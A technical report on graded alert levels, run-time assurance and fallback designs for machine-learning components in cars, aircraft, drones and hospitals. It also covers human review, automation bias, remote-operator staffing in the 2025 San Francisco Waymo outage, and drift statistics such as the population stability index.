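| Automated car | Drives normally | Drives at no more than 12 m/s, keeps a longer gap and does not overtake | Stops away from moving traffic |
| Drone that checks a landing site for people | Lands if it finds nobody | Hovers and checks again | Flies to another site |
| Ventilator with learned settings | Adjusts pressure and oxygen | Makes small changes within a doctor's limits | Keeps ventilating at fixed settings and sounds an alarm |

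### Lower speed and larger margins

An illustrative calculation shows how much a lower speed helps. The car needs 0.1 seconds to process an image and apply the brakes, and its persistence rule waits another 0.3 seconds before it accepts a red alert. It then brakes at 6 m/s². From a speed v, it stops within

d = v · (0.1 + 0.3) + v² / (2 · 6)

At 20 m/s, the car travels 8 metres before it starts braking and 33 metres while braking, or about 41 metres in total. An amber limit of 12 m/s cuts the total to about 17 metres. This 40% cut in speed reduces the stopping distance by almost 60%, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

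If the car is driving at 20 m/s when a stationary vehicle becomes visible through fog 30 metres ahead, it hits the vehicle at about 42 km/h. At 12 m/s, it stops with 13 metres to spare.

But the car has to reach the lower speed before it needs the shorter stopping distance. Slowing from 20 to 12 m/s at 2 m/s² takes four seconds and 64 metres. If the car drives into a fog bank and goes from green to red within a second, the amber limit does little. The team has to set the amber threshold so that it triggers at least four seconds before red, or let the car brake harder at amber.

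A vehicle can also increase its margins without changing speed. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) discusses two methods from car research. One replaces an uncertain estimate with a worst-case value. If the software estimates that the road allows braking at 6 m/s² but the estimate is too uncertain, the car might use 3 m/s² instead and allow 75 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The other enlarges the box that a network draws around each detected object, by an amount that depends on how accurately the network placed its boxes during training.

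Neither method helps if the network misses a pedestrian, because there is no estimate or box to adjust. The worst-case method also fails when the network is wrong but reports low uncertainty. One version of it tolerates more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. Fenn and colleagues doubt that aviation would accept this, because its design rules call for margins against unforeseen conditions, and small reductions in these margins across many aircraft and airports could add up unnoticed.

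### The Simplex architecture

A fallback is easier to trust if it is simpler than the component it replaces. Engineers have used this idea, called the Simplex architecture, in control software for decades. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces it to papers from 1998 and 2001.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. A developer has a slow sorting program that has been proven correct and a fast one that nobody has managed to verify. The system runs the fast program first, but allows it only to rearrange items, not to add, delete or change them. A verified checker then tests whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, whatever errors the fast program contains.

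Simplex checks whether a moving machine would remain stable after carrying out a command, because there may be no way to check whether the command is the right one. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest, including poor ones.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller builds on control laws that the Boeing 747 had used for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the secondary one could handle. Such a design works only if errors in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, and the simple controller always runs on time.

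Simplex protects better against a learned component's bad commands than against its errors in perceiving its surroundings, because commands are easier to check. A monitor can use physics to predict where a steering command will take a car. But checking whether a network has missed a pedestrian requires finding the pedestrian, which is the task that needed a network in the first place.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

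The standards organisation ASTM turned the idea into a standard for aircraft, mainly unmanned ones, with the number F3269. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), calls the method run-time assurance. It works as follows:

1. An input manager checks the incoming data, for example for impossible values and for measurements that contradict each other.
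2. The complex function, such as a neural network, produces an output. It does not need the evidence of correctness that aviation normally demands.
3. A safety monitor compares this output, or the behaviour of the whole aircraft, with a trigger threshold.
4. A switch passes on the output as long as the threshold holds. Otherwise the monitor selects a trusted recovery function, and the switch passes on that function's output instead.
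5. The recovery function keeps the aircraft within safe bounds. If the aircraft comes back within the threshold, the monitor may return control to the complex function.

Crossing the trigger threshold starts a recovery. If the system crosses the safe bounds, the run-time assurance has failed. If the car in the stopping example must never come within 5 metres of an obstacle, the recovery has to start about 46 metres away at 20 m/s and 22 metres away at 12 m/s. ASTM allows thresholds to change during operation in this way. It also requires designers to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

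The protection covers only conditions in which both a monitor and a recovery function work. If a car's monitor works only in daylight and its fallback needs a hard shoulder, the car is protected only in daylight on roads with a hard shoulder. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, designers must fill such gaps with further monitors and recovery functions or prohibit operation in those conditions. They also need to develop the monitors and recovery functions as rigorously as the danger of the complex function demands.

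The US Air Force uses this kind of system on its F-16 fighters, with the pilot as the untrusted function. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the flight path is clear. Software can calculate whether a flight path meets the terrain, so this danger is much easier to monitor than a neural network's mistakes.

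Fenn and colleagues accept that run-time assurance works well in aviation but see a problem with using it for learned components. Under current practice, a designer could develop the monitor and fallback to level A, the strictest, and the learned component only to level C. The monitor must then detect every failure condition of the component in all operating conditions, and they are not sure this is feasible. The runway-detection results give good reason for doubt, since the three monitors together missed about half of the network's errors.

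F3269 has no amber level, but a designer can add one by making a restricted mode the first of several recovery functions. The standard requires an order of priority among these functions.

### Backup and supervision in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the non-binding technical report on AI and functional safety, covers similar designs for industry in general. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) describes three of them, based on a draft of the report. In the first, a detector finds unsafe conditions and switches to a backup that uses no AI. The backup may do nothing, if this is safe. In the second, a supervision function restricts the AI to a set of safe actions. In the third, used if neither of the others is possible, several learned components vote or have their outputs combined. Standards Australia's *SA TR ISO/IEC 5469:2024* (2024), an identical edition of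 the published report, has clauses on switching, supervision and redundancy.

Supervision is a natural response to amber, and switching to a backup is a natural response to red. At amber, a supervision function could cap the car's speed at 12 m/s (about 43 km/h) even if the sign classifier reads a higher limit, and still let the classifier lower the speed further. The cap works even if nobody can tell whether a particular reading is correct, but it does not protect against every error, because 12 m/s is too fast in a 30 km/h zone.

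Voting needs components that fail on different inputs. Egawa and Mariani suggest using different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors, which makes voting expensive.

### A drone that looks for people

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested two monitors and a switch on the drone described earlier, whose network looks for people on a landing site. One monitor checked whether the drone's height, speed, camera angle and position were within the ODD. The other checked the same four image measures as the out-of-distribution monitor in the runway experiment. The switch treated the network's detections as trustworthy only if both monitors accepted the image.

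The drone made 12 flights in October 2022, all but the first over mannequins. On six flights, the researchers deliberately broke the ODD's limits for height, speed or camera angle. They labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand and compared the results for all 587 with those for images inside the ODD.

| Images | Share of detections that were correct | Share of mannequins found |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 0.51 |
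| Inside the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The ODD monitor was clearly useful here, unlike the one in the runway experiment, which did little better than random rejection. The size of the improvement partly reflects how many difficult flights the researchers chose to make. Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, so a drone needs to check more than once before it lands.

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape on the lens to blur the images. The edge measure was at most 0.01 on that flight and at least 0.1 on the others, so a simple limit could separate the blurred flight from the rest. The other three measures hardly changed. Milder blur is harder to detect, as the runway experiment showed.

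The switch marked detections as untrustworthy on an operator's screen but did not steer the drone. A human pilot was the fallback. The flights therefore tested how well the monitors select usable images, not automatic recovery. The position display used three colours, with green inside the permitted area, amber near its edge and red outside. Torens and colleagues suggest similar warning levels for the ODD, to give the pilot time to act before the network becomes untrustworthy.

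The ODD starts at a height of 20 metres, so the drone leaves it during every landing. The drone can use the network to check the site from above, but nobody can rely on the network during the final descent. At 2 m/s, that descent would take ten seconds, long enough for someone to walk onto the site, so an automatic landing system would need another detector for low heights.

### NASA's centreline tracker

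*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) extends run-time assurance with a second network. The system, tested in a flight simulator, guides an unmanned aircraft along a runway. A network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline, and a conventional controller steers. If the active network breaks a rule, the monitor first checks whether the other network is suitable. If neither network is suitable, a switch activates a trusted fallback.

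The rules came largely from simulated runs. One network had trained only on images from 9 a.m. It worked well in the morning and even better around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 p.m. By mid-afternoon, the aircraft's shadow on the runway made the tracker useless. The resulting rule permits operation from 9 a.m. to 2.30 p.m., which the researchers describe as half an hour too generous. Clock time is also a crude substitute for the position of the sun, since shadows change with the season and the direction of the runway.

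He and Schumann also simulated dirt on the lens. The network that performed better overall failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image, so the monitor switches to a second network when dirt appears there. The second network performs worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt. This amber response is useful because the aircraft can keep moving without relying on the network that dirt affects more.

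Another rule forbids the aircraft to be far to the right of the centreline and still pointing right for more than ten seconds. Both measurements come from the network, so the rule raises no alert if the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline while the aircraft is heading for the grass. A check on the network's estimate would help, and *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts one from satellite navigation, where receivers test whether signals from several satellites are consistent. The landing system's network also estimates the uncertainty of each feature it detects in the image.

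He and Schumann show how the networks perform in different conditions, but they give no figures for how often the complete system, with its monitor, switch and fallback, keeps the aircraft on the runway.

### When the machine cannot stop

On an aircraft in flight, a red alert has to trigger a handover rather than a shutdown. If a learned flight controller fails, another controller has to take over at once, as in the Boeing 777. ASTM uses the term "fail functional" for recovery that keeps a machine working, perhaps with reduced performance.

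Terminating the flight is acceptable in a few cases, but not for an air taxi with passengers. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of unmanned cargo aircraft that fly low over unpopulated land. If an aircraft leaves its permitted area, the run-time assurance system terminates the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area.

An air taxi that wrongly detects a person on its landing site can hover and check again, fly to another site or ask a pilot for help. All of these use time and energy. Torens and colleagues point out that a false detection can become dangerous once the alternatives run out, and that an attacker might cause false detections at several sites at once. The right response to red therefore depends on how much energy is left. An air taxi with a full battery should go elsewhere, but if it has only two minutes left, landing while the detector is uncertain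 may be the least dangerous choice. The designers have to decide this before the first flight.

Two devices at the same bedside can need opposite responses. Sha describes a pump that gives morphine when a patient presses a button and must stay safe even if the patient asks for too much. Refusing a dose leaves the patient in pain but prevents an overdose, so giving no doses is a reasonable fallback for a while. A ventilator has to keep working, so if a learned component adjusts its settings, the fallback could be the last settings a doctor approved. These will not suit the patient forever, so an alarm must bring someone to the bedside within a stated time.

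A fallback also has to last as long as the machine needs it. Fenn and colleagues call a fallback with reduced performance "limp home" and ask how often it would be in control. If a car spends 10% of its time in a mode designed for rare emergencies, the safety case has to treat that mode as normal operation.

### Hazards of switching

Stopping a car in a moving lane can cause a collision from behind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 1,000 emergency stops causes such a collision, and that ignoring a correct red alert leads to an equally serious collision one time in 200. If 32% of red alerts are correct, as in an earlier example, stopping every time prevents 1.6 collisions per 1,000 alerts and causes one. If only 16% are correct, stopping prevents 0.8 and still causes one. The car would then be safer without the emergency stop, though slowing down might still be worthwhile.

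Pulling over is safer than stopping in the lane, but the car has to find the hard shoulder and check that it is empty. To do this, it may need the same camera and network that have just triggered the red alert. A fallback can avoid relying on them by using another sensor. It can also follow an escape path that the car planned while the alert level was still green, but that path becomes outdated within seconds as other vehicles move.

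Changing controllers can disturb the machine. If the learned controller is steering three degrees to the left and the fallback would steer one degree to the right, an instant switch jerks the wheel. ASTM requires designers to prevent such harmful effects. He and Schumann's switch can phase out the old controller gradually, but at 20 m/s, mixing the two commands for half a second would leave the rejected software partly in control for 10 metres. ASTM F3269 also allows only one source of output at a time. The fallback could instead start from the last accepted command and move quickly towards its own.

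Repeated switching is dangerous because each change can disturb the machine, and other drivers cannot predict a car that keeps braking and accelerating. Hysteresis reduces the problem, and He and Schumann add a rule that limits how often the system may switch between the same two components. Such a limit should apply only to returns to the learned component, because otherwise it could block a switch to the fallback when the aircraft needs it.

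## Matching human review to the alert level

An automatic fallback can stop a car or keep a ventilator running, but people have to decide whether a hospital should keep using its scan software. Their time is scarce, so a traffic-light scheme needs to specify who reviews what, how soon, and what action they may take.

### Who decides at each colour

Different people should handle alerts about a single output and alerts about the whole component. If the monitor marks one head scan red, a radiologist reads that scan without relying on the brain-bleed software. If it marks the software itself red, someone has to switch the software off for every patient. The table uses invented values to show how a hospital might assign people.

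| Alert level | Who decides | How fast | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green scan | A second radiologist, who re-reads a random 5% | Within a week | The images, with the software's result hidden until the end |
| Amber scan | The duty radiologist | Within 15 minutes | The images, the software's result and the reason for the alert |
| Red scan | The duty radiologist and a second reader | At once | The images and the patient's history, without the software's result |
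| Red component | The clinical lead, or the duty consultant at night | Within 30 minutes | Recent errors, the number of alerts and any recent changes to scanners or software |

The sampled checks at green are easy to drop when staff are busy, but they are the only reviews that can find errors the monitor missed, because the other reviews cover only amber and red scans. The sample has to be random, because people who choose their own cases tend to pick interesting ones. It may also take months to find an error. If the hospital has 800 green scans a month, a 5% sample contains 40. If the software is wrong on 1% of green scans, a month's sample has only a 33% chance of containing an error, but over a year the chance is above 99%.

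At red, the person in charge needs to be on duty and have the authority to stop the component without asking anyone. Stopping the software should also take less evidence than restarting it, for the same reason that a car should leave the green level more easily than it returns to it. If the hospital can still read its scans without the software, a wrong stop only slows work for some hours.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for this kind of planning, developed from a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. The test of oversight is whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so signing a form doesn't count.

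The framework has three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects one report. Systemic oversight covers many cases and can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. In the head-scan example, the radiologist overrides a wrong result, a clinical safety officer watches for patterns, a committee may limit the software to certain patients, and the clinical lead may suspend it and report to the vendor. The alert colour of a single scan is a matter for real-time oversight, and the alert colour of the whole component is mostly a matter for systemic oversight.

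Gaube and colleagues also list what an overseer needs. The relevant information must exist, and the overseer must notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to act. An action that helps must also be available in time. These conditions help find rows in a plan that will not work. For example, a radiologist who receives an amber alert without the reason for it may have only the colour to base a decision on.

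The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. The exercise shows that the template helps people find gaps on paper, but the researchers did not measure whether using it reduced harm.

### Stanford's Ensemble Monitoring Model

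A radiologist can't give every scan extra attention, so it helps to know which of the software's results are doubtful. Researchers at Stanford University built the Ensemble Monitoring Model to identify them. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the monitor works with software that detects brain bleeds.

Five other models with different architectures independently judge the same scan. The monitor then calculates what share of them agree with the software's result. The monitor needs only the software's answer, not its internal signals. Hospitals usually can't inspect those signals because they buy such software as a closed product, so they can't use methods like the box monitor in the runway experiment.

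The level of agreement sorts each scan's result into one of three groups. If agreement warrants more confidence than the software would deserve without the monitor, the radiologist can proceed (green). If it warrants about the same confidence, a closer look is sensible (amber). If it warrants less, the radiologist might seek a second opinion (red).

Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on nearly 3,000 scans and compared the errors it caught with its false alarms. When the software reported a bleed, the alerts improved accuracy whether bleeds were common or rare, and the benefit far outweighed the burden of false alarms. When it reported no bleed, the alerts brought modest gains where bleeds were common. Where bleeds were rare, false alarms often outweighed the gains because the software already made so few errors.

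An invented example shows where this pattern comes from. The software finds 90% of bleeds and wrongly reports one in 5% of healthy scans. The monitor flags 60% of its errors and 2% of its correct results. For 1,000 scans, this gives:

| Share of scans with a bleed | Software's result | Errors flagged | Correct results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Bleed | 21 | 5 |
| 30% | No bleed | 18 | 13 |
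| 5% | Bleed | 29 | 1 |
| 5% | No bleed | 3 | 18 |

When bleeds are rare, about half of the software's bleed reports are wrong, so a monitor has many errors to catch among them. The "no bleed" results contain only five errors, and the monitor raises six false alarms for each one it finds.

Reviewing six false alarms for every missed bleed may still be worthwhile. If a review takes five minutes, the hospital spends an hour and three quarters on 21 reviews to find three patients with bleeds who would otherwise have waited in the ordinary queue. Accuracy figures don't reflect this benefit because they give a missed bleed and a false alarm equal weight. Fang and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds for each clinical setting, so an emergency department and an outpatient clinic in the same hospital may need different ones.

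The monitor's own errors are harder to deal with. They typically occur on scans with very faint bleeds or features that look like bleeds. Radiologists find these scans difficult too, so the monitor is most likely to give a false green where they most need a warning. Its performance also differed by gender, age and race, probably because the training data contained too few patients from some groups. The hospital should check its green sample separately for these groups, because a good average may hide a poor result for one of them.

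### Trust in a green signal

Stanford's comparison shows which errors an alert could expose, but not what radiologists do after seeing a green signal. A reassuring signal can make people worse at catching errors. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer, and this judgement worked much like a green monitoring level. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they saw none.

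The problem arose when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when the AI's answer had no apparent support, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when it did. That drop is large enough to take seriously, although the numbers are small and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may have belonged to harder questions.

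With the AI's help, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. It led them to correct 110 wrong answers, but also to change 23 correct answers to wrong ones. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would see the improvement but miss the 23 new errors.

Other experiments found effects of very different sizes. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error.

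*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an older mammography experiment that found the largest effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

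These studies do not establish a single rate of automation bias. Their tasks differed, and the mammography experiment combined a period of perfect advice with an error rate that would probably get a real product withdrawn. But every hospital that introduces good software creates a milder version of this sequence, with a long run of correct results before the first serious error. Experience reduced automation bias in the mammography study but did not eliminate it.

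Time pressure may make automation bias more severe. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Pathologists under time pressure did not show it more often, though there were perhaps too few cases to detect a difference. But they followed the AI's errors more closely, so their mistakes tended to be more serious.

A common remedy is to have people record their own opinion before they see the machine's. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this, and 15 of 23 still gave up a correct answer when the sources seemed to support the AI. Recording the first opinion is still useful because it lets the hospital count how often people switch from a right answer to a wrong one. For the random sample at green, the second reader should finish before seeing the software's result. Otherwise the check is subject to the same bias it is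 supposed to measure.

### Alarms that people stop heeding

The opposite failure is alarm fatigue, in which people who have had many false alarms respond more slowly, check less carefully or ignore the alarm. Fang and colleagues warn that unnecessary alerts can undermine trust in this way, but they counted false alarms and give no figures for how radiologists reacted to them. The experiments on automation bias don't measure alarm fatigue either, because they test how people treat advice, not how people respond after repeated alerts. The size of the effect for graded alerts on ML components is therefore uncertain.

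Frequent false alarms are still a concern. In the earlier example of a monitor with 92% accuracy, only 32% of red alerts were correct. If the false alarms wear reviewers down until they approve 30% of the real errors the monitor flags, the safety gain falls by 30%. Testing the monitor alone would not reveal this loss, because the monitor's performance would be unchanged.

Gaube and colleagues add two reasons why attention fades. People are bad at watching passively for long periods, and employers often set productivity targets that reward accepting the AI's output quickly. A radiologist who has to finish 60 scans in a shift will see every amber alert as a delay.

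A team can compare how many alerts its reviewers can handle with how many the monitor produces. A radiologist who needs five minutes for an amber scan and has 15 minutes free each hour can review three an hour. If the monitor produces six an hour, the hospital could raise the threshold until it produces three, but it would then be basing the risk it accepts on the size of its staff. Adding a reviewer or using the software for fewer kinds of scan would be more honest.

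### How many operators a fleet needs

Driverless taxis have a similar limit. When a car is unsure, it can send a question to a remote operator and wait for the answer, which is an amber response with a person in it. An illustrative fleet has 1,000 vehicles. Each asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes an operator one minute. That makes 500 requests an hour, or 500 minutes of work:

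operators occupied = 1,000 × (1/2) × (1/60) ≈ 8.3

Eight operators would fall steadily behind, and nine would have almost no slack to absorb irregular arrivals and requests that take longer than others. If arrivals are random and handling times are exponentially distributed, as queueing theory usually assumes, about half of the vehicles would have to wait with ten operators on duty. The average wait across all requests, including those answered immediately, would be 18 seconds. Twelve operators would cut the share that waits to 18% and the average wait to three seconds.

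If an event makes every vehicle send requests ten times as often, the work rises to 5,000 minutes an hour, which needs about 83 operators. If only 12 are on duty, they can answer 720 requests an hour. Waiting vehicles don't send new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing, but by then only about 144 of the 1,000 vehicles are moving. About 840 are waiting for an operator, with an average wait of about 70 minutes.

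Waits across a fleet can therefore rise from three seconds to over an hour without any operator working more slowly. Staffing for the average, even with a comfortable margin, does not protect against an event that affects all vehicles at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

Such an event occurred on Saturday, 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some of them, a car sent a remote operator a request to confirm its choice. These requests spiked, creating a backlog, and cars stood in already congested streets until someone answered.

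Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that each stop lasted at least two minutes. A city emergency dispatcher waited 53 minutes on Waymo's first-responder hotline. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

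The cars could mostly handle traffic lights that had lost power. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. Asking a person to confirm is a cautious response when one car does it, but it caused the blockage when several hundred cars made the same request.

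Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles. They answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously. At the rates in the illustrative example, 3,000 vehicles would occupy 25 assistants, so 70 could handle just under three times the normal load. Waymo's real request rate may be quite different, but a tenfold surge across the fleet would probably overwhelm any team sized for normal load.

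A person with authority to stop the service could have limited the damage. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over only after the backlog had formed. Its managers told a city hearing in March 2026 that they had wanted passengers to finish their trips, and that the power company's estimates of when the lights would return had been too optimistic. A fixed rule would have helped, such as one that stops the fleet from accepting new passengers in an area when the average wait for an operator stays above one minute for five minutes. Queue length can have amber and red thresholds like any other measurement.

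Asking operators the same question hundreds of times also makes little sense. One person could decide that all cars in a district should treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops without asking an operator. Stanford CIS, a centre for technology law, noted in a comment that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company handles each car separately.

Waymo's main change follows this approach. Its cars now receive information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark signals more decisively. The company also told the hearing that it had revised its response to power cuts, improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort operational problems by priority. It would not say how long stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. Since July 2026, California law has required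 operators of driverless vehicles to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

Fewer requests also mean fewer human checks. The effect on safety depends on how often operators' answers used to change what the car did, a figure Waymo's account does not include. If operators nearly always agreed with the car, the checks mainly added delay.

Flooding caused the next surge. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams in November 2026 because they could not get through flooded streets during a storm, and that Waymo paused its service again. Information about power cuts doesn't help with floods. A company can prepare only for the shared causes it has thought of, so it also needs a general rule for what the fleet does when too many cars request help at once.

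### A safety layer, or someone to blame

The case for human review is that people and software make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software misses 5% of brain bleeds and a radiologist reading alone misses 4%. If their misses are independent and the hospital acts on a bleed that either one finds, together they miss 0.2%. People can also use information that the software lacks, such as the patient's history, and they can notice when something is wrong with the whole situation, such as every traffic light in a district being dark. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical measures.

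The radiologist and the software are unlikely to miss bleeds independently, because faint bleeds are hard for both. Two sensors that use the same kind of network have the same problem. If the radiologist misses 40% of the bleeds that the software misses, the pair misses 2% of all bleeds. That is ten times the rate for independent errors, but still half the 4% that the radiologist would miss alone. If the radiologist comes to trust every "no bleed" result, the pair misses 5%, and patients would be better off without the software. The benefit of adding the software therefore depends on how the radiologist uses its results.

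Critics say that organisations often add a reviewer without giving that person a real chance to prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues, who favour oversight, describe the same danger as an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible but lack the means to act. If a radiologist has only 30 seconds and a green label to go on, the hospital can still blame them for signing the report, but the review has not made the patient safer.

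Human review can also introduce errors. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote operator whether the bus had its signals on. According to the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, the operator answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The operator made a mistake, but Waymo had also decided that one answer from a person in another state was enough to release a car that had stopped correctly. It could instead have designed the car to stay put while its own cameras showed the stop arms.

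Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven American operators of automated vehicles about their remote assistance and found that safety practices varied a good deal between companies.

The critics are right about many existing arrangements, but their argument applies only to badly designed review. An assessor can tell good review from bad by counting how often the reviewer prevents harm when the component is wrong, then subtracting the cases where the reviewer turns a correct output into a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues' experiment shows that researchers can count both kinds of change, and a hospital can do the same if it records first and final opinions.

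If the reviewer prevents few errors, giving them more time, better information or more authority may be enough to fix the problem, depending on the cause. Where no person could respond in time, as when a car has a fraction of a second to brake, the safety case should not count human review as a safeguard, and the automatic fallback has to be good enough without it.

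## Detecting gradual decline across many cases

If a sign classifier misreads one sign in 100 this year and one in 50 next year, the decline can be seen only in the error rate, not in any single output. Estimating that rate takes many cases. The software easily logs millions of inputs and outputs, but few of them come with ground truth.

### Input statistics, output rates and distances

A team can detect gross faults by tracking average image brightness, the share of images that the fast monitors reject, or how often the classifier outputs each class. For example, if a hospital's brain-bleed software flags 14% of scans one week and 2% the next, something has broken.

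Slow decline is harder to see this way. In the earlier example, 100 of the hospital's 1,000 monthly scans show a bleed, and the software flags 95 of these. If it also flags 45 healthy scans, the monthly total is 140. If it starts to miss 15 bleeds a month instead of five, the total falls to 130. Chance alone moves the total by about 11 from month to month, so a month with three times as many missed bleeds looks ordinary. The rate of flagged scans can also change while the software's performance stays the same, for example because an icy January brings in more head injuries.

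Statistical distances compare whole distributions instead of single averages. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest difference, across all possible values, between the share of training cases and the share of recent cases below a value. If 30% of training images and 45% of recent ones are darker than some brightness level, and no other level gives a larger difference, the distance is 0.15. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it also reflects how far values have shifted.

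Neither distance shows how much accuracy the component has lost. *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes an experiment meant to link distance to accuracy. The institute's engineers added blur and fog to German traffic-sign images and formed 1,500 batches of 50 images, on which a classifier did progressively worse. For each batch, they measured the distance between the network's internal values and those for the training data. They then fitted a curve that converts distance into an expected error rate, so that in service the software can estimate the error rate from the distance alone.

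The estimates ran from 0 to 0.11 on ten ordinary batches of traffic signs and from 0.88 to 1.00 on ten batches of photographed house numbers. This is an easy test, because house numbers look little like traffic signs. For a person detector, the estimates were at most 0.15 on familiar photographs and about 0.44 on street scenes from another collection. Fraunhofer IESE does not compare the 0.44 with the detector's actual error rate there, so the test shows that the method distinguishes the two collections but not that its estimate is accurate. A curve fitted to blur and fog may also give badly wrong estimates for a new sign design.

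### The population stability index

The most common distance with colour bands comes from credit scoring, where banks want to know whether today's borrowers resemble those on whom they built a model. For the population stability index (PSI), an analyst sorts the values into B categories. If p₀ⱼ is the share of reference cases in category j and pⱼ the share of recent cases, then

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − p₀ⱼ) · ln(pⱼ / p₀ⱼ)

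The index is zero if all the shares match. Suppose a team divides its training images into four equal groups by brightness, and the recent shares, from darkest to brightest, are 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%. The PSI is 0.105.

By custom, a PSI below 0.10 is green, 0.10 to 0.25 is amber and anything higher is red, so these images are just inside amber. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the bands to Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring, which gave them in an example without a statistical test behind them. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) also found that people use them without reference to error rates. The bands vary between sources, and *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, the manual for the statistics package Minitab, puts the start of a severe difference at 0.2.

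Small samples can turn the index amber or red by chance. If nothing has changed, the PSI of n recent cases with B categories averages about (B − 1)/n. With ten categories and 50 cases, that is 0.18, so the average result for a stable population is amber. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several settings and counted how often the index reached 0.25.

| Recent cases | No change, 5 categories | No change, 10 categories | True PSI of 0.1, 5 categories | True PSI of 0.1, 10 categories |
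|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

Minitab warns that the index tends to rise with sample size, which is the reverse of what these simulations show.

Potgieter and colleagues also count the last row against the index, because the index almost never turns red there even though the population has shifted. This is a little unfair, since a true value of 0.1 belongs at the bottom of amber, and the index puts it there when the sample is large. A more serious problem is that nobody has linked the thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25 to any loss of accuracy, so the PSI may turn red for a harmless shift or stay green for a harmful one.

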